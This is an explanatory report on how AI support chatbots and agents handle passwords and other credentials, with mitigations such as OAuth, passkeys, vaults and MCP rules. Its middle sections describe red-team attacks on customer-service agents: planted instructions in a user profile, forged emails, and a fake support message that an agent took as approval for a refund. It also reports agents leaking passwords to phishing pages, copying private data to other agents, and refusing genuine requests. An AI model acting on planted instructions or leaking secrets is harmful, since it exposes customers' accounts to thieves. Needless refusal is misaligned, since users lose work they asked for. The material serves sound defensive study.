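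Many of the attackers wanted short usernames, such as first names and names of countries, which collectors buy. The hackers behind the video valued what they took at more than half a million dollars. The attacks also affected the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Someone also posted pro-Iranian images on the old Obama White House account. Meta confirmed that break-in but disputed that the attacker had used this method.

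According to a listing by the Maine Attorney General, the breach began on 17 April 2026 and was discovered on 31 May. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reports that the news site 404 Media had seen Telegram messages suggesting the flaw was several months old. Meta announced on 1 June that it had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Those reports don't prove that the fix had failed, because some users may have been late to notice an earlier theft, and sellers on Telegram had a reason to keep buyers interested.

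Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta counted 37 people in that state. Roth (2026), in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*, quotes Meta's definition of the total as users whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta called the figure an "upper bound" because some of the resets may have been legitimate. This Week in Security instead presented it as a minimum, writing that "at least 20,225" people had received notices that their accounts were compromised.

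The intruders could have seen email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and private messages. Meta said it didn't know whether they had taken any of this.

### Who or what failed

Meta said that the support tool had worked as intended and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". The system failed to check whether the email address in the request matched the one on the account, so it sent a password reset link to the attacker. The video shows a code and a button rather than the link Meta describes, but the same check is missing in both versions.

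Schneier disagrees about the main problem. He expects Meta to block this trick but argues that there are many others, which companies can't block "as a class", and that chatbots built on language models aren't trustworthy enough for account recovery. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares these chatbots to human support staff, whom criminals have long talked into giving access to other people's accounts.

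If Meta's explanation is right, the missing check mattered more than how readily the assistant helped. Ordinary software could have compared the two addresses and refused the request, whatever the attacker wrote to the model. A web form without that check would have failed too. The verification tool in *VAmoS Part Deux* does this kind of checking outside the model. Schneier's objection is stronger where the model decides whether a customer has proved their identity. It is not publicly known how much Meta left to its model.

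### What a code typed into the chat proves

Entering a code sent to an email address proves that a person can read mail at that address. To recover an account, they must also show that the address belongs to the account's owner. The attackers had just supplied the address themselves, so entering the code did not show that they owned the account.

The check might have looked sound in the chat log, because the assistant asked for a code and the user supplied the right one before the assistant went ahead. If the assistant had sent the code to the address already on the account, the attackers would not have received it, and the same exchange would have been reasonable proof. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication. Krebs on Security adds that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form of multi-factor authentication Instagram offers, would probably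 have stopped it.

This fix doesn't help people who have lost access to the old mailbox, who are among those who most need account recovery. For them, the company needs another proof of identity. It could ask for an old password, a date of birth, a photograph of a passport or a code from a phone it already has on file. Only the phone code requires no other new information from the user.

After an incident like Meta's, a company has good reason to demand more proof of identity. Meta switched off the tool, cancelled the reset links and put every account that might have been affected behind a mandatory security check. Other operators may respond by adding required fields to their chatbots. That would make impersonation harder, but the chat would also collect more identity data and perhaps more credentials. This is an inference from operators' incentives, since no one has compared what support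 chatbots asked for before and after the Meta case. An operator can avoid this by collecting proof of identity through a separate sign-in form whose contents never reach the model.

### Weak identity checks in other support chatbots

Other support chatbots have had the same kind of weakness as Meta's. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, a company that connects businesses with researchers who look for security flaws, presented several of them in 2026 at the hacking conference DEF CON 34. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the research earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends.

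| What the company relied on | How the check failed |
|---|---|
| The sender's address on an email to the chatbot | An attacker could forge the address and add their own as a copy recipient, so that they also received the reply |
| Technical checks that an email is genuine | An email could carry two sender addresses; the mail system checked the attacker's, and the chatbot looked up the victim's |
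| A limit on guesses at an emailed code | The attacker could write the same address in a slightly different form and get three more guesses |
| The last four digits of a social security number, on an automated phone line | De Ceukelaire tried combinations until one opened the account |

Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, and a phone line that lets people call back and start again may never stop the guessing. The trick with the emailed code works in fewer cases, because the company must keep the same code for each attempt and recognise both forms of the address as one account.

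Other flaws let an attacker exploit the company's reputation or its access to secrets. One chatbot could continue a conversation by email. De Ceukelaire sent it a message that appeared to come from a victim, and got the chatbot to send that person a phishing email from the company's real support address.

Some companies also let an AI agent read the support inbox where they receive password reset codes for their accounts on other services. An attacker could email the agent an instruction to pass on the next message from one of those services, then request a password reset there. When the code arrived, the agent would send it to the attacker without anyone at the company typing or reading it.

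In another case, De Ceukelaire registered the username "sitemap" on a company's website. The chatbot's software routinely collected the page at the address matching that username as a trusted source, so it also collected the instructions in the user's profile. The instructions took effect when a customer typed a particular phrase. The same method could presumably make a chatbot ask for a password, as in the earlier example of the router advice page.

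Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also doubt that human review solves the problem. An email can contain one message for people and another for software, so an employee may approve a reply after reading a harmless message that differs from the one the agent read. In another example, an attacker types what looks like an earlier message from the company's support team, and the agent treats it as approval for a $4,200 refund.

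The rewards suggest that the companies considered at least some of these flaws serious. But the write-up doesn't include the number of chatbots that De Ceukelaire tried without success, so it doesn't show how common the flaws are. It also describes a researcher's tests rather than thefts from customers.

### AI agents in bank accounts

Some customers give their passwords to an AI agent that works for them. This became a public dispute in October 2026, after Mills reported in Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that major US banks were detecting AI agents in customers' accounts. The banks called these agents "unauthorized", meaning that the bank had not approved them. In most cases the customer had allowed the agent in and supplied the login details, although most banks require customers to sign in themselves. Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*) that many cases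 were "just going to be customers giving their username or password" to an agent.

Mills's sources also described agents that telephoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the customer. This part of the report is less certain because the sources were anonymous and one bank executive admitted having trouble telling whether a customer had authorised an agent. An agent that appears to a bank to be acting independently may be doing what the customer requested. According to people familiar with the decision, Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, but its spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

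Mills doesn't report whether the agents asked for the passwords or the customers volunteered them. If a customer told an agent to pay a bill, the agent would reach the bank's sign-in page and need a username and password. It could then ask for them without being instructed to, which would be a clear example of a model inferring that it needs a credential.

An agent with a full login can usually do whatever the customer can do online, including moving money. Akoya (2026) points out that one-time codes may not stop it, because an agent with access to the customer's email or text messages may be able to complete that check too. Akoya benefits from such warnings because it sells banks a way to share customer data without passwords, but the point is sound, since a code sent to a phone is weak evidence that a person is present if software reads the phone's messages.

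Bank of America emailed its customers to ask them not to share usernames or passwords with AI tools. It warned those who do so anyway that "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). A Chase spokesperson likewise said customers should not give their login details to anyone.

The email doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. Keverenge notes that federal protections for unauthorised electronic transfers still apply whatever a bank writes to its customers, but it is hard to decide which transfers are unauthorised. If a customer gives an agent a password to pay a $90 bill and it sends $900, the customer agreed to the access but not to the payment. Akoya says banks can be liable for unauthorised transfers even when an outside app caused the problem.

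Each party should arguably bear the loss. The customer chose the agent and ignored the warning. The agent's maker controls its behaviour and can test it, which the customer can't. The bank can limit payments and watch for unusual ones, although American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that banks built their fraud defences for people, not for agents using a customer's own login.

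Customers also have good reasons to delegate. An agent that pays bills on time may greatly help someone who is ill or who finds a bank's website hard to use. Several executives told Mills they expected customers to want agents and the industry to need a compromise. Banks already let budgeting programs such as Quicken see account information but not move money, and most have given AI agents the same access or are moving towards it.

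That would cover an agent that tracks spending, but not one that pays the gas bill. If a bank offers no approved way to delegate payments, a customer who wants the service has to share a password, which gives the agent far more access than it needs. The trading company Robinhood has tried accounts for agents that keep the money separate, set limits and include a switch to shut the agent off, but according to American Banker the customer carries the risk. Such limits reduce the possible loss, which makes the question of who pays less pressing but doesn't settle it.

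### What incident reports leave out

A chatbot's role in a breach can be hard to find in official records. The Maine Attorney General's listing for the Meta breach has "Other" as the description and a blank field for the type of information taken. The link to AI appears only in the attached letter and its file name, so a researcher searching such listings by type of breach could easily miss the case.

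Reports of phishing sites have other gaps. LevelBlue found a page that appeared to display the passwords and one-time codes collected by the fake Meta chat, but it didn't publish a count of victims. Such reports also leave out people who became suspicious and closed the window, so they can't show how often the approach works. Many are written by security companies that sell protection against the frauds they describe, which gives them a reason to publish a new technique after seeing it once, as Trustwave did with the DHL chatbot.

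Password requests from legitimate companies' chatbots are even less likely to appear in the records. If the broadband company's chatbot asks for the portal password and then reschedules the engineer's visit, the customer has no reason to complain and the company has no breach to report. There may be a complaint or a breach to report if someone later steals the stored conversations. Even then, a customer whose account is emptied months afterwards may not remember typing the password into a support chat.

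## What happens to a credential typed into a chat

Once the broadband company's chatbot has moved the engineer's visit to Tuesday, it no longer needs the customer's portal password. But the password is still in the conversation, and several computer systems may hold copies of it, so even an honest company can expose it long after the chat has ended.

### One password and its copies

The operator usually saves a transcript of the chat, including the message with the customer's password, so that staff can look into a complaint later.

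A password typed into a chat becomes part of the conversation so far (the model's context), which the operator's software sends to the model again at every later turn. When another company runs the model, each of those copies leaves the operator's systems, and the operator's contract may determine how long that company keeps them.

The tool call contains the password too, and developers often log tool calls in full to trace errors. If the chatbot transfers the customer to a person, it may pass on the transcript, in which case the support system stores the password in a case record, possibly on a third company's servers.

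Different people can read each copy of the password, and each copy may have its own deletion date. Deleting the chat from the customer's screen may leave the other copies in place. Changing the password makes every copy useless for that account, but a customer whose appointment has been moved has little reason to think of doing that.

### Printed output that returns to the model

A tool can also send a secret back to the model by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are downloadable packages of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts for it to run. They sampled 17,022 skills from a large public marketplace, ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials, and reviewed by hand the skills that seemed to expose credentials. They found that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials.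 The developer had been careless in 437 of these, and the other 83 were malicious.

The careless skills contained 1,371 flaws, and debug logging accounted for 1,007 of them (73.5%). A developer who wants to check that a sign-in works may have the script print the access token. On the developer's own computer, the token appears on the screen and usually does no harm. But agent software adds what a script prints to the model's context so that the model can see the result, which makes the token part of the conversation.

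One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and the refresh token used to get new ones. Someone with access to the agent could ask it to show the tokens. The researchers also extracted them with instructions planted in outside content. In the broadband example, a leftover line of code that prints the tool's inputs would put the password back into the context along with the new appointment's confirmation. A vault that keeps secrets from the model would not help if a script printed them.

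The 73.5% is a share of the flaws, not of the skills. Most of the skills had no confirmed leak. The credentials included many API keys and tokens, so the study doesn't show how often support tools print customers' passwords. It does show that a secret is hard to remove once it has spread. After developers had deleted credentials from their published code, Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 copies made by other people.

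### Memory and messages between agents

Some chatbots save notes for use in later conversations. ChatGPT does this by calling a tool named "bio" with a short text about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from the accounts of 80 people who had donated their data. ChatGPT wrote 96% of them without a detectable request from the user to save or change something. About 28% of the notes contained personal data as EU law defines it, a broad category that includes names. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for passwords.

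An agent with a memory tool is more likely to save information that its task requires. *AgentTell* (2026) describes tests of web-browsing agents in which the "secrets" were private facts such as the user's occupation. The agents recorded the fact in memory in 93.3% of sessions when an earlier task required it, and in 25.5% when it did not. Recorded facts later leaked in more than 80% of cases, whether or not the task had required them. If the same holds for passwords, one that a tool requires is more likely to end up in memory than one the user mentions in passing. But models may well be more careful with a password than with a job title.

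Agents that share a task can also copy information to one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. In tests with five older models, private data that the task did not require appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7% and in final answers in 27.2%. At least one of the three contained such data in 68.9% of runs. A company that checked only the final answers would have missed about six in ten of the affected runs.

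El Yagoubi and colleagues count unneeded sharing between agents as a leak, even when both agents belong to the same company. That standard is strict, and most of the copies this sharing creates may never harm anyone, but each copy is another place where a thief could steal the data.

### Secrets found in real conversations

Researchers can look for secrets in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them in return for free access. For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran a sample of these conversations through software that detects personal information. The software found personal information in more than 70% of queries, but most of it was names of people and organisations, including names in stories that users had asked ChatGPT to write. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often people reveal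 something harmful.

The same software marked some strings as international bank account numbers. Mireshghallah and colleagues checked these by hand and found that none were bank account numbers and most were API or subscription tokens for services such as Telegram.

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched for such keys in 82,843 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that contained computer code. The researchers found text resembling an API key or other secret in 1,380 conversations, but many had only placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to replace. They trained a classifier to remove these, which left 209 conversations for them to read. They found real secrets in 111, and in 84 of those the user had supplied the secret. Some users had pasted the same key repeatedly, so the 84 conversations contained 34 distinct keys.

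That is about one coding conversation in a thousand. The figure probably undercounts the secrets in those chats, since the search relied on telltale labels and the classifier favoured long, random-looking strings. They could easily miss an ordinary password such as a pet's name and a year. The figure also doesn't measure how often chatbots ask for secrets, because programmers often paste a key, without being asked, along with the code they want fixed.

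Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not publish the keys they found, because some were still in use more than a year after the conversations. The owners had agreed to share their chats, but probably few remembered that the text contained a working key.

### Support cases stolen through the Drift chatbot

In August 2025, thieves stole support records from many companies through Drift, a chatbot that the sales software company Salesloft provides for business websites. According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves obtained the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. They used these tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data.

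Larsen and colleagues at Google concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the thieves searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data company Snowflake. They also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the campaign had potentially affected more than 700 organisations.

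One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 17 August an intruder copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The stolen data consisted of:

- the subject lines of the cases
- the text of the correspondence, including any secrets that customers had pasted into it
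- contact details, such as company names, email addresses and phone numbers

The intruder did not get attachments. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for its own secrets and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. That count doesn't include passwords or other companies' keys, so Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

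Cloudflare did not ask customers for secrets in support cases, but its support records still contained the 104 tokens. Similarly, a company that removes every password request from its chatbot may still collect passwords unless it also filters what customers type. There is no evidence that customers typed the 104 tokens into the Drift chat itself. The chatbot mattered because its connection to Salesforce gave the thieves access to the support records.

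The case also shows that cancelling a stolen OAuth token does not recover data the thieves have already copied. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, without anyone having to change a Salesforce password, but by then the thieves had copied the support cases.

### Applicants' chats with McDonald's hiring chatbot

In 2025, most McDonald's franchisees used McHire, a hiring website run by the software company Paradox.ai. Its chatbot, Olivia, collected applicants' contact details and the shifts they could work. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry describe how they got into the site on 30 June. A sign-in page for Paradox staff accepted "123456" as both username and password, which gave them access to a test restaurant's account.

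The account let them view a test application, whose record number was about 64 million. When they requested a lower number, the system returned another applicant's record without checking whether they were allowed to see it. The records could include names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and answers to forms. The records also included a credential that applicants hadn't typed, a token for signing in to the site as the applicant, which gave access to the original chat messages.

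ian.sh puts the number of applicants whose data was within reach at more than 64 million. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) gives a much smaller figure for what the researchers actually viewed. They downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Paradox added that most of the chat records in the system contained no personal information, that no social security numbers were exposed, and that nobody else had used the test account.

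One figure estimates what an intruder could have reached, and the other counts what these two people took. Paradox's point about records without personal information suggests that fewer than 64 million people were at risk, but the company gave no total. Krebs on Security (2025) also questioned the company's claim that the lapse was an isolated incident, because other recent security breaches had involved its employees in Vietnam.

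Neither the theft nor the discovery depended on fooling a language model. Carroll and Curry tried planting instructions in their chat with Olivia, but this failed. They got in through an old password and a missing permission check, weaknesses that could have exposed any database. Chat records are an attractive target for ordinary break-ins like these because people type things into chats that they would never have been asked for on a form.

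### Agents that can be phished

Bank customers who give their login to an AI agent also let the agent decide which websites receive the password. Like a person, an agent can type the password into a fake copy of the bank's site. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often seven models made that mistake.

They invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health providers, and gave the agents made-up passwords and personal details. Everything ran on a local simulator. Each phishing case had a genuine counterpart with the same service and style of request. The phishing pages had one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelt domain, another company's branding or a certificate warning.

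In the "directed" tests, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In the "autonomous" tests, the agent had the user's account details and only had to sort through an inbox, which contained either a phishing email or a genuine request. The leak rate is the share of phishing runs in which the agent submitted any account information. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine runs in which it submitted no form.

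A third set of tests measured recovery. The phishing email was about a real need, such as a bill, and the agent could find the company's real web address in its stored account details or an older email. It succeeded if it signed in at the real site and gave nothing to the fake one.

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Inbox: leaks | Inbox: false refusals | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
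| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 8.2% |

Three of the Llama figures (its directed false refusals and both inbox rates) are averages calculated from more detailed results.

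When the user supplied the link, the agents usually treated it as approved and signed in. If the fake site then showed a second page asking for identity or financial details, they filled that page in too. In the inbox tests, every model leaked less, but most did not complete about half or more of the genuine requests.

Some of those false refusals may have been good judgement. The user had asked the agent only to sort the inbox, and many people would rather be told about a request than have an agent sign in to their bank because of an email. In the recovery tests, Opus 4.8 never signed in at the real site, but it flagged the problem in 722 of 768 cases and leaked nothing. The benchmark counts that as a failure to recover, although the user could have taken over.

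### What helped the agents recognise fake sites

Because the services were fictional, the agents didn't already know their real addresses. In the directed tests, supplying the official domains, with an instruction to check the site's address against them before signing in, cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% and its false refusals from 25% to 1.6%. All seven models leaked less, and five also refused fewer genuine requests. The tests added the domains and the instruction together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

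General advice to act safely had little effect on GPT-5-mini, which still leaked credentials in 70.3% of phishing runs. When the user asked it to check the site first, it leaked them in 9.4% of runs, compared with 59.9% for a neutral request, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. An agent can be careful without refusing everything if it knows the correct domain.

Many of the remaining leaks involved pages that had the correct domain but used unencrypted HTTP, which can let others on the network read or alter the traffic. Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of the directed cases with these pages, but in only 9.4% of those with a misspelt domain. When given the official domains, Sonnet 5 still leaked in 12.5% of all phishing runs, the same as the share of runs that used HTTP pages.

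The HTTP cases also put the password at risk, though a page at the company's own address arguably isn't phishing in the usual sense. Excluding those cases would lower Sonnet 5's overall leak rate in the directed tests from 20% to about 10%, and Opus 4.8's from 31% to about 23%. The agents would still have given passwords to many plainly fake sites. Ordinary software could block an unencrypted page without relying on the model.

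The models avoided the fake site more often than they found the real one. Their recovery rates ranged from 0% to 27.7% across 672 cases in which recovery was possible. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, but it still leaked in 10.4% of cases and neither recovered nor leaked in 61.9%. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when the stored account details included the full sign-in address, but in only 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an older email.

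These rates don't predict how often an agent would lose a real password. Half of the directed and inbox cases were phishing, a far higher share than among the sign-in requests most people receive, and a real bank's domain may already be in a model's training data. Stronger models than these seven are now available. The comparisons between conditions are more informative, and they support giving the agent a trusted address, much as a password manager stores each password with its domain.

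### A security company's tests of OpenClaw

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports tests by Okta, which sells software for managing sign-ins, including those of AI agents. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on different models. In one test, the agent had to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It put all its stored credentials, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token, into the email field, although nobody had planted instructions on the page. The agent was running on a small model built without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence of how mainstream models behave.

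In another test, the user asked OpenClaw to set up a recurring task on the social network X, and the agent asked for the user's login details in a Telegram chat. The task was ordinary, and no attacker was involved. Kirk and Daly don't give the number of attempts. They point out that chats with Telegram bots lack end-to-end encryption, so Telegram and anyone else with access to the chat could read a password typed there.

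## Moving sign-in out of the conversation

Customers can prove who they are on a separate page instead of typing a password into the chat, so the chat records contain no password to leak. The company's software can then tell the chatbot who has signed in without sharing the password.

### The broadband example without a password

Suppose the broadband company puts its chat button inside the account portal. The conversation about Thursday's engineer visit then works like this:

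1. The customer signs in on the company's website. The site gives the browser a session token, which the browser sends with every later request.
2. The customer opens the chat. The chat software uses the token to find the account, and notes in its own records that this conversation belongs to it. That note is the session mark.
3. The model receives a line of text stating that the customer has signed in. It receives neither the password nor the session token.
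4. The customer picks Tuesday at ten, and the model calls the tool with the visit's reference and the new time.
5. The software adds the account number from its own records, checks that the visit belongs to that account, and moves it.

The tool no longer needs a password, or even a postcode:

```json
{
  "name": "move_engineer_visit",
  "description": "Move the signed-in customer's engineer visit.",
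  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "visit_id": {"type": "string"},
      "new_time": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["visit_id", "new_time"]
  }
}
```

A thief who reads the transcript learns that someone signed in but can't use that to sign in again. The session token has to stay out of the model's context because a thief could use it. NIST accepts browser cookies, which usually hold such tokens, only as short-term secrets for keeping a session going.

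The software supplies the account number, as in *VAmoS Part Deux*, so typing a neighbour's number into the chat has no effect. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) likewise bars servers from treating a typed claim such as "I am joe@example.com" as proof of identity, because anyone can type it.

Some customers will open the chat from a public help page instead. The chatbot can answer general questions there and show a sign-in button when the customer wants to change something. But the fake Facebook support chat in Messenger also sent people to another page to enter a password, so customers who often follow sign-in links from genuine chatbots may be less suspicious of a fake one. It is safer to start the chat after sign-in, or to ask customers to open the company's app themselves.

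Customers who have forgotten their password can't sign in first, and they are among the people most likely to contact support. They need a recovery process with its own checks, and Meta's assistant failed at that process.

### OAuth, step by step

If the chatbot needs access to an account at another company, the broadband company's own sign-in page isn't enough. In the earlier calendar example, OAuth works as follows:

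1. The chatbot's server sends the customer's browser to the calendar company's sign-in page, along with the permission it wants, such as reading the calendar.
2. The customer signs in there and approves the request.
3. The calendar company sends the browser back to the chatbot's server with a short-lived code.
4. The server exchanges the code for a token directly with the calendar company, and stores the token under the customer's account.
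5. When the model later calls the calendar tool, the server adds the token to the request.

The model needs only the list of free afternoons. The server still holds a token that a thief could use, as the Drift thefts showed, so the permission should be narrow and the token should expire. OAuth also works only if the other company offers it for the task, and banks may not offer it for payments.

### Passkeys and NIST's requirements

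A separate sign-in page keeps the password out of the chat, but a convincing copy of that page can still collect it. Passkeys are meant to prevent this. When the customer sets one up, the device creates two linked keys, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each sign-in, the website sends a random number, the customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The website then checks the signature with the public key.

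The device also ties the passkey to the website's domain and won't use it anywhere else, so a lookalike site gets nothing it could use on the real one, even if it fools the customer. A chatbot can't collect the passkey by asking for it either, because the customer has never seen the private key and so can't type it.

NIST calls this tie to the domain verifier name binding. According to Yubico's *NIST SP 800-63-4*, it is one of two methods that NIST recognises as phishing-resistant. The other, channel binding, ties the response to one connection. NIST states that one-time codes are not phishing-resistant, since a person can type one into a fake page.

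The 2025 guidelines set three levels of assurance for signing in. They also limit how long a session may last before the user has to sign in again.

| Level | What the user must prove | Phishing-resistant sign-in | Longest session | Longest time without activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor, such as a password | Optional | 30 days (recommended) | No set limit |
| 2 | Two factors | The service must offer it | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
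| 3 | Two factors, including a key that cannot leave its device | Required | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

At level 2 the service must offer a phishing-resistant method, but NIST doesn't require every customer to use it. If the broadband company chose that level, it could offer passkeys and still accept a password with a texted code. A fake support chat could then ask for the password and the code. It could also tell a customer with a passkey to pick "sign in another way". US federal agencies, by contrast, must require phishing-resistant sign-in for staff, contractors and partners who use federal systems.

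Many passkeys sync between a person's phone and computer, so losing one device doesn't lock the person out. An interim supplement to the previous revision had already described synced passkeys as phishing-resistant when implemented correctly. The 2025 revision allows synced passkeys at level 2 but bars them at level 3, where the private key must stay on one device.

### A vault that adds the secret later

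Some services accept only an API key. For example, the broadband company might send appointment reminders through a text-message service that identifies the company by its key. A customer can't sign in to that service, and the model shouldn't hold the key. The company can put the key in a vault, a separate store that adds it to the request after the model decides to send a reminder.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the risk from a secret in a chat or prompt into five stages:

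- **Introduction:** someone puts the secret into a message, a system prompt or a tool's settings.
- **Propagation:** the software copies it into logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
- **Trigger:** planted instructions, a malicious tool or an ordinary model error causes the agent to reveal or misuse it.
- **Execution:** the secret lets someone read, change or delete data.
- **Persistence:** the secret goes on working outside the original conversation.

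A vault can prevent the first two stages because it keeps the secret out of the text that the model reads and the surrounding software copies. It doesn't prevent execution, because an agent that can send one reminder through the vault can also send ten thousand unless something else limits the number.

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault. The model, or code it runs, names a "connector", a record of one outside service and its secret. Trusted software then adds the secret to the request, but only if the request is going to the address on that record.

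They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, each with one connector, and scored 16 probes against results they had specified in advance. With the GitHub connector, code in the test environment made a successful signed-in request without holding a credential. The researchers searched that environment, including 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs often keep credentials, and found no secrets. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the GitHub token. OpenAI's API rejected another request because it had no key, so the vault hadn't sent the token there either.

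All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the other connector, for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database, FRED, didn't work. FRED requires its key in the web address, and the connector was set to put the key in a header, a separate part of the request. The request failed without exposing the key. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so the security score was still 16 of 16 even though one of the two connectors was unusable.

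This design has an advantage over a vault that passes secrets to a tool's own code, because that code might print them, as the carelessly written skills did. In the GitHub test, the vault added the token outside the process that ran the code, so a leftover debugging line could not have printed it.

The test was small, and the product's maker ran it on its own account. It shows that the separation worked in one configuration on one day. The researchers didn't test redirects to other addresses, browser tools or a connected service that an attacker had taken over, and they didn't verify how the vault encrypts or deletes secrets. They also didn't try to trick a model with planted instructions, which they describe as the most valuable next test.

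The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale of up to 25. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, for planted instructions from 25 to 12, and for a connector with too much power from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The first drop seems to assume that people stop pasting secrets once they have a vault, but customers may keep typing them into the chat.

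A vault also puts many secrets in one place, so it needs strong protection of its own. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and apps. In June 2024 it disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets stored for its hosted apps, and it advised affected users to replace their keys. The disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took every secret.

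### How MCP's rules changed

The Model Context Protocol has its own rules for keeping secrets out of elicitation, the feature that lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), which introduced the feature in June 2025, bars servers from using it to request sensitive information. It doesn't define "sensitive", and it gives a server that needs an API key no other way to ask for one.

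A month later, Barbettini and Dawson (2025) argued in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* that this gap pushed developers towards workarounds, including asking for API keys in ordinary forms. They proposed a second mode, in which the server sends the user to a web page. The November 2025 version of the protocol added this mode.

Since then, servers may not use a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. They must send the user to a separate web address for these, a method the protocol calls URL mode. The July 2026 version keeps both rules but changes how the messages travel. Previously, the server could notify the user's program that the user had finished on the web page. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes that notice, so the program now repeats its original request to find out whether the user has finished.

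The newer versions of the rules are looser in one respect. They define sensitive information as secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions, and they leave names, email addresses and usernames to the server's discretion. A one-time code fits the definition, although the list of examples omits it. A passport number doesn't clearly fit, because it identifies a person but usually grants no access by itself. The current wording may therefore not cover the restaurant tool that asked for a government ID number, though the June 2025 wording could well have.

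A dishonest server can also ignore the rules. A form can label a text field as an email address, a web address or a date, but not as a password. The user's program, which MCP calls the client, would therefore have to recognise a forbidden request from its wording.

Even honest developers can't always use a separate address, because some clients don't support it. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* compares ten clients and development kits as of August 2026. VS Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cloudflare's agent kit supported both modes. Claude Code documented both, but a user had reported that URL mode failed. Four others supported forms but either didn't support URL mode or didn't document it, and Gemini CLI and Claude.ai supported neither mode. If a client accepts only forms, the server's developer has to get the secret some other way or break the rule. Support may have grown since,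 as Anthropic began adding the July version to its products on 28 July.

### How an attacker could misuse the address

Suppose the customer uses a general assistant connected to the broadband company's MCP server, and the server needs to read the customer's calendar. The server replies to the tool call with a web address and a short explanation. The client shows the address and lets the customer choose whether to open it. If the customer agrees, the calendar company's sign-in page eventually opens in a browser, and the client repeats the call. The client can detect only that the customer agreed to open the page, so the server checks whether the sign-in has finished. The server then returns the free afternoons if it has, or repeats the sign-in request if it hasn't.

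A malicious server could send the customer to a lookalike page instead. Model Context Protocol therefore requires the client to:

- show which server is asking
- display the full address, with the domain clearly visible
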